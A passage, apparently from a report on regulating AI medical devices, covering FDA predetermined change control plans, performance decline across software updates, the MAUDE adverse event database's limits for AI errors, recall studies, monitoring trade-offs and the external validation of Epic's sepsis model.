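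- **Performance evaluation.** The company fixes its measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it, and checks that a gain in sensitivity has not cost too much specificity.
- **Update procedure.** The company describes how the new version will reach hospitals, how it will inform users and revise the labelling, and how it will monitor performance afterwards. It may also need a way to return to the old version.

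If a new version fails its evaluation, the company must record the failure and not release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is reasonable if, say, someone loaded the wrong files. But a version with a 5% chance of passing by luck has nearly a 10% chance over two attempts, so the company needs a good explanation for the first failure.

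The plan ends with an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Retraining on images from a new scanner might make the stroke software worse on images from the old ones. Raising its sensitivity might cause so many false alarms that the reordered reading list is no longer useful. Changes can also interact, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If a company may make or skip each of ten changes, it could end up with any of 1,024 versions.

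The FDA may ask for revisions to the plan during the review. If problems remain, it can authorise the device on condition that the company withdraws the plan. A company that later wants to alter an authorised plan will generally need a new application.

### Which changes a plan can cover

Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Within those limits, the FDA considers three types of change potentially suitable for a plan: retraining that improves measured performance, accepting input from new sources or of limited new types, and some changes to how the device is used, such as adapting the software to a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

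The guidance has six invented examples. The table summarises five of them.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder, site by site | The same retraining, if the company has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
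| Ultrasound assistant for shoulder examinations | Retraining that raises both sensitivity and specificity | A new claim of better performance in some of the children it covers |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
| Imaging system sold with a drug that shows up cancers | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set level | A new group of patients, or a different dose of the drug |

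The ventilator example shows how strictly the FDA reads a plan. The company retrained the model as planned but could not use the reference standard it had named, which is the method for deciding the right answer in each test case, such as a panel of doctors. That alone required an application. In the feeding tube example, the new function was as accurate as the old one but still needed a review because nobody had planned for it.

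If a company departs from its plan, the FDA would generally regard the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. The agency could seize the device or seek a court order.

Plans can include updates that software makes automatically, without a person approving each one. The FDA is cautious about these and suggests that companies set clear limits on how far such updates can go. Li and Wang (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that an authorised plan does not permit unrestricted learning after release.

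### A full example: the patient monitor

The remaining example in the guidance is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Too many false alarms can lead nurses to ignore real ones, so the company plans to retrain the model on more data. Under its plan, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

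The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes of instability, the margin is two percentage points, and the retrained model detects 89.5% with far fewer false alarms. Whether the retrained model passes depends on how uncertain the estimate of that half-point loss is.

Suppose the old and new models disagree on 4% of episodes. With 1,900 episodes in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.4. The whole interval is inside the two-point margin, so the company can release the new version. With 230 episodes, the interval runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 2.1. The true loss could exceed two points, so the new version fails even though the estimated change is the same.

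The number of positive cases a company needs for such a test is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / d²

where q is the share of cases on which the two versions disagree and d is the margin. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives a new version that is exactly as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing. With q at 4%, a two-point margin takes about 785 cases and a one-point margin about 3,100. Halving the margin quadruples the work.

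If the retrained monitor passes, the company updates the labelling, informs users and records the change in its own files. It does not send the FDA an application.

In a second version of the example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this but needs a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Earlier warning could be much more valuable to patients than fewer false alarms, but it is a different claim, and a wrong prediction could lead doctors to treat someone who was never going to become unstable.

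### Different versions at different hospitals

A company can propose to make the same change everywhere or to adapt the device to each site. The FDA wants the plan to explain which local conditions justify any local changes. The labelling should describe the version that a site's users have, and the company may need to monitor different sites in different ways.

In the ventilator example, the company retrains its model to suit patients with a particular disorder at different hospitals. It checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, using limits it set in the plan, and installs the update only where it applies.

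Local adaptation could make a device considerably better, since hospitals differ in their patients and machines. But if the stroke company adapts its software to fifty hospitals, its one authorised product becomes fifty versions, and the company has to test each one with a single hospital's cases. A hospital that sees 300 strokes a year would need more than ten years to collect the 3,100 cases needed to confirm a one-point margin. With one year's cases, the company could reliably confirm only a margin of about three points.

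The company could pool cases from all fifty hospitals, but the pooled result would be weak evidence about whether each version suits its own hospital. A local plan therefore seems easiest to justify where the adaptation is simple, such as adjusting an alarm threshold, or where losing a few points of accuracy could do only minor harm.

### What the public can see of a plan

Koios DS helps doctors assess thyroid nodules on ultrasound. Li and Wang report that the FDA cleared version 3.8 on 2 July 2026, and that the FDA's record for that version lists an authorised predetermined change control plan. In an earlier version, the thyroid function analysed regions that the user selected, described the nodule in terms the doctor could edit, and helped to estimate the risk.

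It is hard to say how many devices have plans, though a researcher could count them from the FDA's authorisation letters, which give each plan's title and version number. Most of the applications with plans that the FDA had reviewed by December 2024 were for devices that used machine learning, and the agency described interest in the plans as strong.

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary include the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance a new version must reach and how users will learn of updates. Companies may leave out trade secrets. If they follow the recommendation, a hospital could learn roughly what may change but might not see the data behind a particular update. Fewer than half of the earlier public summaries that Lin and colleagues examined gave even a sample size.

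Li and Wang advise hospitals to track which version they have installed and to check whether a proposed change falls within the plan. This requires staff who can read a plan, and a public description precise enough to compare the change with.

### How small losses add up

A single device can lose accuracy over successive updates, just as a chain of predicates can. If a plan allows each update of the stroke software to be one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it, ten quarterly updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% in two and a half years.

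Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where a similar decline can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied it in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). They treated a policy for approving updates as a long series of statistical tests and simulated different policies. Performance regularly declined over time under simple policies with no guaranteed limit on errors. Two policies that controlled wrong approvals across the whole series limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates. The guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same, but in a hospital they rarely do for long.

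The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original device. With a one-point margin, the tenth update must still detect at least 89% of strokes, apart from errors in the test itself. The patient monitor's plan uses this method. But a fixed comparison does not protect improvements. If retraining raised sensitivity to 95%, a later version could drop to 89% and still pass.

This may be a good reason for the FDA to recommend comparing each candidate with both the original and the latest version. Even with both comparisons, a device that had reached 95% could lose a point at each update until it was back at 89%. A plan could prevent this by requiring the company to compare each candidate with the best version so far, but the company would then reject more updates, including some that are better in other respects.

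Section 515C requires a company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan. A competitor therefore cannot benefit if the predicate's performance declines after such changes. This protection can lapse once the FDA clears a new application for the updated device, because that version can then serve as a predicate, as RAPS (2024) reports. In that review, the FDA looks at the device's current performance but does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, so a small loss in performance could become part of the new baseline.

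Chance is a further problem, because even a strict test sometimes passes a bad version. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give a formula for the worst case. If every proposed version is too weak, and each has a probability η of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of G versions gets through is

1 − (1 − η)ᴳ

With η at 5%, the chance is 40% after ten updates and 92% after fifty.

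Their remedy is to divide a fixed allowance for error among all the updates made over the system's life. If the total allowance is δ, update number r gets about 6δ/(π²r²). Because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never total more than δ, however many updates there are. With a total of 5%, the first update may have up to a 3% chance of wrongly passing, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. For the stroke software, the tenth update would need about three times as many test cases as under a flat 5% limit.

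Sun and colleagues tried the method on AI agents that analyse data from studies, such as those testing whether two versions of a drug deliver the same dose to the body. They aimed to keep wrong positive decisions to no more than 5% of cases. When nobody checked the updates, the error rate reached 9.8% in one experiment and 18.3% in the other. With the method, it stayed at or below 4.5%. But the test data were simulated, so the testers could make as much as they liked, whereas a maker of stroke software has to find scans of real strokes and pay experts to label them.

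Reusing the same test scans would be cheaper, but developers can learn from repeated results and end up with a model that suits those scans particularly well. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme example, in which a version decides every stored case correctly and every other case wrongly. New test data avoid this problem, but a change in the score may then come from the data rather than the model.

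### Telling a better model from an easier test

Scientists at the FDA address this problem in a paper on adaptive devices. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, consider a device whose model and test data both change at each update. They propose three measures. If S(model | data) is a model's score on a set of test data, the first two are

learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)

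potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)

Learning is how much better the new model scores than the old one on the same data, so the improvement is due to the model. Potential is how much the old model's score falls on the new data. A high potential means that the new model has something to learn, perhaps because the new data include a new group of patients.

Subtracting one from the other gives a useful result:

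learning − potential = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | old data)

The right-hand side is the change in score that a company would ordinarily report. The score rises only if the model's improvement outweighs the increase in the data's difficulty.

Suppose a company reports that its model's score has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and potential is −0.2, so the whole improvement comes from an easier test. If the old model scores 0.6 on the new data, learning is 0.2 and the improvement is real. The company reports the same figures in both cases, so a reviewer could tell the cases apart only by asking it to run the old model on the new data.

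Retention measures how well the new model does on the old test sets. It is a weighted average of the model's scores on those sets, with recent sets counting more. In the version Burgon and colleagues used, each step back in time multiplies the weight by about 0.61. After three updates, the most recent old test set counts for about 50% of the total, the one before it for 30%, and the original for 20%.

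The team tested the measures on a small neural network that classified X-rays as showing disease or not. They simulated changes in the patient population by mixing images from two collections and two types of X-ray equipment. Each experiment had an original model and four updates, with 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing at each step. They repeated each experiment 25 times. They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

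In one experiment, the patient population shifted gradually from one group to another. Potential was highest at the first update, when the new group appeared, and learning closely tracked potential. Overall performance and retention stayed fairly stable, so the model adapted to the new patients without getting much worse on the old ones.

The team then repeated the same shift but limited what the model could learn by freezing every layer except the last. Performance declined over the four updates. Retention stayed stable, but learning fell short of potential at every step. An assessor who saw only the falling score might have suspected that the model was losing what it had learned earlier, when the actual problem was that it could not adapt.

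In the last experiment, the population changed faster and passed through three groups. The score was highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that the good result came more from easier test data than from a better model. When a new group arrived at the third update, the score fell slightly but retention rose, because training on the harder images had improved the model's performance on the earlier ones. A rule that rejected any version that scored lower than the previous one might have blocked this update.

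These are small experiments with one type of network and artificial shifts, and every dataset had equal numbers of patients with and without disease. The measures have no pass marks, so a company would have to justify its own. With the weights used here, the original test set counts for less than half of 1% of the retention score after ten updates, so the score would barely reflect a decline confined to the kinds of patients in that set. A plan that used retention would still need a separate comparison with the original device.

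All three measures are easy to calculate if a company has kept its old models and test sets, so a modification protocol could realistically include them. They would help most in plans with frequent updates, where it is otherwise hard to tell why a score has changed.

### What a plan saves when systems multiply

The regulator with a hundred systems in the earlier example needs 4,500 weeks of assessors' time over five years: 1,000 for first approvals, 2,000 for changes and 1,500 for monitoring. If each system had a plan that added two weeks to its first approval and covered three-quarters of its later changes, the regulator would spend 200 more weeks on first approvals and save 1,500 on changes. The total would fall by 29%, to 3,200 weeks. If the plans covered every change, it would be 2,700 weeks.

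The saving would help the FDA's device centre, which had lost more than a fifth of its workforce by August 2025, according to a ProPublica analysis that The FDA Group reported. But the total work still grows in proportion to the number of systems. A thousand systems would require 27,000 weeks of work even if plans covered every change.

A company might save some time by using the same protocol for several products. If it makes twenty devices that read CT scans, it could collect scans and keep test data separate in much the same way for all of them. The FDA would still have to authorise a plan for each device, because pass marks and risks depend on the device's purpose.

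Companies still have to test each change. The FDA expects them to produce the same information about it as they would have put in an application, and to keep it on file. A hundred systems, each updated twice a year, would have a thousand updates in five years. If each update had to meet a one-point margin on about 3,100 new positive cases, the companies would need about 3.1 million such cases. They will probably reuse cases or accept wider margins, and outsiders often won't be able to tell which.

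A plan helps only with changes a company can foresee. If a product depends on another developer's base model, the company may not know what the model's next version will change, and so cannot describe it in advance.

Monitoring may even take more work than before. A frequently updated device can have several versions in use at once. When something goes wrong, someone has to find out which version the hospital was running and whether an update caused the failure.

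## Detecting failures after approval: the US adverse event database

Once a device is on sale, the FDA learns of most failures from reports that manufacturers and others send in. These go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency receives more than two million reports a year, on devices of every kind, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. RAPS says manufacturers submit more than 95% of them.

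### Who must report, and what

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a serious injury as one that is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or impairment, or needs treatment to prevent it. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications, including any claim on its label, or to perform as intended. A device has "caused or contributed" to harm if it may have been a factor, even through poor labelling or a user's mistake. A reasonable suspicion is therefore enough to require a report, and filing one is not an admission of fault.

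The table sets out the duties described in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA, within 30 days | To the FDA, within 30 days | To the FDA, within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer, within 30 days | To the FDA and the manufacturer, within 30 days | To the manufacturer, within 30 days, on the same condition |
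| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient centre | To the FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days | To the manufacturer, within 10 working days | No duty |

Manufacturers must report within five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Doctors' offices don't have to report, though anyone may do so voluntarily.

### One missed stroke, from the ward to the database

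Suppose the hypothetical stroke product fails to flag a woman's scan. The scan waits two hours in the ordinary queue before a radiologist reads it and finds the stroke. By then the best time for treatment has passed, and she permanently loses the use of her right arm, which is a serious injury under the rules.

Before a failure can be reported, someone at the hospital has to notice that the software contributed to it. A radiologist who sees a stroke on a scan from the ordinary queue, for example, may not check whether the software should have moved the scan up.

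A doctor who does notice may still not consider it reportable. The company claims a sensitivity of 92%, so the software will miss eight strokes in a hundred even when it works as labelled, and the doctor could reasonably conclude that nothing malfunctioned. Under the rules, a serious injury is reportable if the device may have been a factor, even without a malfunction, but few doctors are likely to know this.

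If the doctor tells the right colleague, the hospital has ten working days to inform the manufacturer, but it does not have to inform the FDA. If the woman had recovered fully without needing treatment to prevent permanent damage, the hospital would not have to inform anyone.

The manufacturer must then evaluate the complaint. It may decide that the delay came from a shortage of radiologists, or ask the hospital for the scan and get no answer. If it reports the case, its staff choose a code for the problem. A poorly chosen code or a vague description can hide the case from anyone who later searches for missed strokes.

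Five things therefore have to happen after the woman's injury: someone notices the software's part in it, someone suspects the software, someone tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer is persuaded, and the resulting report is one that others can find. If 40% of the cases reaching each step passed it, only about 1% would pass all five (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01).

### Late and bundled reports

Reports that reach the FDA often arrive late. Alexander Everhart and colleagues analysed about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time, while 9.1% arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, according to MedTech Dive. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk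 devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. The researchers could not establish why companies reported late or whether the delays harmed anyone.

Some reports also bundle many events together. Under an older programme, companies could report events to the FDA in summaries that never appeared in the public database. They reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The FDA ended that programme in 2019, but a newer one lets eligible companies summarise malfunctions every quarter.

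*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study that found the FDA had also continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. Of the summary reports, 38% listed the device problem as "insufficient information". Another 11% wrongly indicated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

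These figures are for devices of all kinds. Among AI devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 552 of 903 as eligible for summary reporting of malfunctions. If the stroke software misses a scan and the patient is not seriously harmed, the public may see the case only as part of a quarterly total, or not at all.

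### What the database contained on AI devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, made the first systematic study of these reports for AI devices. They matched devices on the FDA's list of AI devices that were authorised from 2010 to 2023 with reports from the same period. They found 943 reports for 823 devices: 857 of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths.

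Two products accounted for 63% of the reports. A system that identifies microbes in patients' samples had 319, mostly of misidentifications, and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app had 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices had more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This seems inconsistent with their own breakdown, in which the four most-reported types of product have 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are clearly concentrated in a few products, but AI devices may not be unusual in this respect.

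A device with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. The two companies may be more diligent about reporting, and many of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote heart-rate monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Many reports were incomplete, and more often so than reports on devices in general.

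| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The second figure for AI devices may be too high, since the paper's counts add up to 65%. Locations may be missing because they belong to a section of the form meant for hospitals and importers, while manufacturers file nearly all the reports. But their absence matters more for AI than for most devices, because the same software can work well at one hospital and badly at another.

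Babic and colleagues also read individual reports and found that the labels could be misleading. Both deaths were of people who used the glucose monitor and whose families had phoned the company, and neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, a company's analysis of a patient's heart gave a negative result, but the patient later had severe chest pain and doctors found the result had been wrong. The company reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst, not the software.

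Babic and colleagues consider "injury" an inaccurate label for that case, but the company was arguably right to use it, since the regulations count a user's error as a way for a device to contribute to harm. However, the label doesn't show whether the algorithm failed. Someone has to read the description to find that out, and even a careful reader may not be able to tell.

### Why hardware categories miss AI errors

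The FDA built its reporting system for physical products such as stents and hip implants. When a pump stops or a wire breaks, one person can see the failure in one device and report it, but many AI errors are visible only across a group of patients.

Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. A report of this one case can't reveal whether the device malfunctioned, because its estimate also implied a 20% chance of being healthy. The error becomes clear only across many patients, for example if the device gives the same 80% estimate to a hundred patients and only 30 have the disease.

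Drift also produces no event to report, because the software does not break. Babic and colleagues distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the patients change, as when older, thinner men use a glucose monitor that a company developed with data from obese younger men. In concept drift, the relation between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes, so the same inputs should now lead to a different answer.

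A good average can also hide errors that affect one group. Suppose the stroke software finds 94% of strokes in nine-tenths of patients but only 74% in the remaining tenth. Its overall sensitivity is still 92%, as the label claims, but the smaller group would have about a third of all missed strokes. An analyst would probably notice this pattern in several hundred complete reports but would not notice it in three.

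A related problem is instability, where similar patients get very different results. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so wrongly flags harmless moles on paler patients. Spotting this requires comparing at least two patients who are alike in every way that matters medically.

The codes that companies choose from reflect the system's origins. In April to August 2026 counts from openFDA, the agency's public data service, the most common code was for an implant's failure to bond with bone (172,790 uses). "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" came second (156,996 uses), and a company could well file a missed stroke under it. But none of the hundred most common codes refers to drift or to worse results in one group of patients. A code meaning that no appropriate term was available had 15,295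 uses.

### What recalls add

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Companies began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices.

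Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more widely used devices, whose faults have more chances to be noticed. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

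Ren and colleagues used a different sample of 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled by August 2024. They searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found nothing in either source. They searched by name, so they probably missed some entries, but these public sources seem to have contained no warning about roughly half of the devices that companies later recalled.

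Companies had recalled 8 of the 16 devices mentioned in both sources. Treating a mention in both as a warning sign is partly circular, because safety notices tell users about corrective action, which may be the recall itself. The team also counted reports whether they came before or after the recall.

Problems with how people used a device were associated with about 3.3 times the rate of recall, but this link is uncertain because the plausible values range from 0.97 to 10.7. Missing information about clinical studies had a weaker association with recall, at 1.4 times the rate (range 0.84 to 3.5).

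Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Software-only products may well be safer, but companies can also fix many software faults with an update that isn't counted as a recall.

### The arithmetic of thin data

Suppose hospitals use a device 50,000 times a year, one use in 10,000 harms a patient, and 1% of these harms reach the database. Then

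50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 harms a year

5 × 1% = 0.05 reports a year

which is one report in twenty years. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share. At 10%, there would still be only one report every two years, and the company would probably have replaced the software several times before anyone saw a pattern.

A thousand such devices would harm 5,000 patients a year and produce 50 reports, nearly all about different products. If reports arrive at random, the chance that a particular device gets two or more in a year is

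1 − e^(−0.05) × (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.0012

so about one device in the thousand would have a pair of reports each year by luck alone. A device ten times as harmful as the rest would have only a 9% chance of getting two. An investigator who followed up every pair would therefore find an ordinary device more than nine times out of ten.

Pooling the reports would help if the devices shared a component. If 200 of the thousand ran on the same base model, they would normally produce about 10 reports a year between them. If a fault in the base model doubled the rate of harm, they would produce about 20. Without a fault, a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 300 years. An analyst could therefore detect the fault in one year, rather than the decades it would take using reports on any single product.

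But the analyst has to know which reports belong together. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists fields for a device's model, catalogue and lot numbers and its unique identifier, but no separate field for the software version or for a component such as a base model.

Like recall counts, the reports don't show how often hospitals use each device. A product with 20 reports from a million uses has a tenth of the report rate of one with two reports from 10,000 uses, but it would look worse to someone who saw only the reports. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates of harm or to compare devices.

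### Too many alarms

A regulator could stop waiting for reports and have every device tested regularly. This creates the opposite problem. If a thousand devices are all working properly and each has a monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate, then

1,000 × 5% = 50 false alarms a month

or 600 a year. Suppose that in a given month ten of the devices really have got worse, and the test detects eight of them. The investigators would then have about 58 alarms to examine, of which roughly one in seven would be real. If each took two weeks, the false alarms alone would need about 1,200 weeks of work a year. The earlier illustration allowed three weeks of monitoring per system per year, and false alarms would use up 1.2 of them.

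A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real failures. Suppose the stroke company gathers 100 confirmed strokes a month from several hospitals, and the software's sensitivity falls from 92% to 85%. If the company raises an alarm at 13 or more missed strokes in a month, it has a 75% chance of detecting the fall in the first month and will have a false alarm about once every 18 months. If it waits for 18 missed strokes, it will have a false alarm in only about one month in a thousand, but its chance of detecting the fall in the first month drops to 24%.

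The company could instead investigate only when a device triggers alarms two months in a row. For the thousand healthy devices, this would cut false alarms from 50 a month to two or three, if each month's result is independent of the last. But a real failure would continue for at least a month longer before anyone investigated it.

Checking groups of patients separately makes false alarms more common. If the company runs ten independent tests each month, one for each group, at a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Across a thousand devices, about 400 would raise a false alarm in any given month. But a regulator can't simply leave these checks out, because they are the most likely to reveal errors that overall averages hide.

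### What the FDA has done since 2025

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's accountability for AI devices as "strong", citing MAUDE as a source of information along with the agency's powers over labelling, recalls and authorisations. Those powers are considerable, but the FDA can use them only on failures it learns about.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), published in September 2025, the FDA acknowledged that the usual tests of AI devices on stored data "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked how to measure the devices' performance in real use, including which measures companies and hospitals use, where they get their data, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It also asked about barriers, incentives and patients' privacy, and was most interested in methods already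 used on a large scale. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

The request proposed no new rules and stated that it was not draft guidance. The clearest change since then has been in public access to reports. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform to replace seven databases that handled about six million reports a year on drugs, devices, food and other products. MAUDE was due to move into it by the end of May 2026. The agency expects to save about $120 million over five years and to publish reports in real time. Researchers may therefore see reports sooner, but the launch did not change who must report or what they must report.

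### Proposed remedies and their costs

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if anything relevant has changed. The update would cover major changes to the training data and to the settings where hospitals use the device, how well the device performs for different groups, and whether similar patients get similar results. The FDA would first consult the industry on which measures to use.

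These updates would cover drift and group errors, which MAUDE does not. But a thousand devices could produce up to 4,000 updates a year, and someone at the FDA would have to read them critically. A company also can't report a change it doesn't know about, such as a hospital's new scanner. Unless the updates use common measures, each company can choose measures that make its product look good.

Better labels would be cheaper. Babic and colleagues support a proposal for labels, like those on food, that describe the patients on whom a company trained and tested its device. A label can't detect drift, but a hospital could use it to check whether its own patients are very different from those described. Labels might also prevent some of the many user errors recorded in the database.

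A registry would record every use of a device, or a fair sample of uses, and what eventually happened to each patient. This would supply the count of uses that MAUDE lacks and capture failures nobody had noticed. The FDA already grants some manufacturers exemptions that let them base their reports on registries, electronic health records or insurance claims.

Registries are expensive because someone has to establish the right answer in each case. For the stroke software, a radiologist's reading may provide it within hours. For a device that predicts cancer, it could take years, and some patients will have moved to another hospital by then. A registry also has to link scans, diagnoses and outcomes, so a leak could expose a great deal about a patient. The risk is greatest for people in small groups, who are easier to identify. Their results are also the most likely to be hidden by an average.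 Hospitals could send monthly totals instead of individual records, but unusual cases would then be harder for outsiders to check.

Automated monitoring would calculate performance continuously from hospital data. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses a simulated year of use to show why the choice of measure matters. The model ranked patients by risk equally well all year, scoring about 0.83, but the typical gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones grew from 0.02 to 0.12 after the fourth month. A monitor that tracked the probabilities would have raised an alarm by month six, while one that tracked only the ranking would have missed the problem. This is a toy example with a built-in fault, so it provides little evidence of how often such a monitor would be right in a real hospital.

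Chakraborty acknowledges that continuous monitoring needs streaming data and statistical systems that many hospitals lack, and that medical outcomes are often sparse or incomplete. A simpler kind of monitor tracks only inputs, such as patients' ages or the make of scanner. It can detect a change immediately, without any diagnoses, but many such changes are harmless, so it would probably add to the false alarms.

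In *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, Ardic and Dinc (2026) suggest a dashboard for hospitals on which each warning level has an agreed response. This at least settles in advance who should act, which is useful when most alarms are false. They accept that organisations have to weigh detailed monitoring against their resources. Hospitals that run their own prediction models already do some such monitoring, but a small hospital with fifty products is unlikely to have the staff to monitor a dashboard for each one.

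Ardic and Dinc also want records that can be traced across software versions. If every adverse event report listed the software version and any shared base model, analysts could pool reports from different products and check whether failures began with an update. This looks like one of the easiest remedies, because the software can record its own version automatically. Companies might object to revealing which base model they use, but the FDA could keep that information confidential and pool the reports itself. The main limitation is that there are already few reports, and dividing them by version leaves even fewer in each group.

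Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the company supplies confirming evidence. The company would then pay for collecting the data and have a strong reason to do it. This would also add to the FDA's work. If clearances for the 1,614 devices on the list lasted five years, the agency would have to decide about 320 renewals a year, nearly as many as the 335 AI devices it authorised in 2025.

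## Sepsis prediction: hospital models outside premarket review

The adverse event database covers only products that count as medical devices. Hospitals also run many prediction models that no company submitted to the FDA. The best-studied of these predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, so a reliable warning would be valuable.

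### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems is the leading US seller of electronic health records software for hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a formula with fixed weights that uses data in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The model came with software hospitals already used, and hundreds of them switched it on without any FDA review.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran the first large independent test of the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They checked the scores it had given 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital over about ten months against which patients developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays.

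The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time (an area under the ROC curve of 0.63), compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic had claimed at least 76% in its information sheet, according to Healthcare Innovation.

With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis (67%). It identified the other 843, about one for every eight alerts. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of these patients, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient who might have benefited.

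Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that each hospital needs to do. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients doctors might otherwise have missed.

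The threshold of 6 was within Epic's own recommended range. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the 0.63, which summarises performance at every threshold. The point about tuning is stronger, but if it is right, a hospital can't rely on the vendor's figures and has to test the model itself.

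Part of the gap arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, while the researchers also required clinical signs. One of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that its definition was imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that scores in later tests of the same model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

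### Warnings that came too late

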